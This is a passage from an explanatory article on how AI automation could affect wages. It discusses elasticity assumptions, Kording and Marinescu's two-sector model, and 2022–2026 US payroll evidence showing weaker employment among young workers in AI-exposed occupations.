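At an elasticity of 10, remote wages barely fall, because each additional remote worker is nearly as useful as the last. Even a human among a thousand AIs still earns most of her old pay. But in-person workers receive only 0.4% of a vastly larger total, and almost everything else goes to the owners of the AI systems. The result depends on the elasticity staying at 10 while remote labor increases a thousandfold, which the accounting and bricklaying example gives good reason to doubt.

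The calculation leaves out tools, vehicles and buildings. At an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that half of the displaced analysts could become delivery drivers and hardly lower drivers' pay, but in practice the new drivers would need vans. Kording and Marinescu account for this by giving the physical sector in their model its own stock of equipment. They found no direct measurement of the elasticity between physical work and "intelligence" work, so they took a value of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing.

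The main simulation holds the stocks of equipment and AI constant while automating a growing share of intelligence tasks. Wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive. Later they fall as more people move into physical jobs and share the same equipment. Changing the elasticity moves output and wages in opposite directions near the end of automation. With an elasticity of 0.9, output grows more, but wages at full automation end up well below where they started. At 0.5, output grows less and wages end up higher than before. Doubling the physical equipment makes wages rise faster early on and reach a higher peak.

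The fall in wages isn't inevitable even in this model. If the stock of AI doubles every six months and full automation takes five years, wages rise throughout and then level off. If the stock doubles only every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, wages dip before full automation, then grow again without leveling off. Wages can therefore depend on how fast the stock of AI grows as well as on what the AI can do.

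In Kording and Marinescu's model, people can move freely between sectors, so everyone earns the same wage. In practice, the furniture shop's analyst can't become an electrician in a month. If she takes an unskilled job or none at all, she loses income even if the average wage rises. Remote jobs now pay about 45% more than others, so many of the people affected could take large pay cuts.

### What employment figures show so far

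In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in physical jobs rises, which can be checked. US payroll data are weak evidence of such a shift. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP and sorts occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. The lab calls the difference modest, and exposure is only a rough guide to whether work is remote.

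The gap is much larger among young workers. For people aged 22 to 25, employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, or a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7% over the whole period. Employment fell substantially among early-career software developers and customer service workers. It also fell more in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI than in those where they work on tasks with it, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

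But this age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, and economists disagree about the cause of the decline. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that junior hiring had fallen in exposed jobs and that the spread of remote work could explain it. Perhaps firms are reluctant to hire beginners who won't have a colleague beside them. The original US research still found the decline after controlling for remote work. Two studies of total employment found no effect of AI, and another found that employment had increased in the more exposed sectors.

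The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 signs of the explosive growth that Barnett's optimistic case would bring. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the growing share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was already rising long before AI agents were available. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't account for, has grown no faster than in other recent years.
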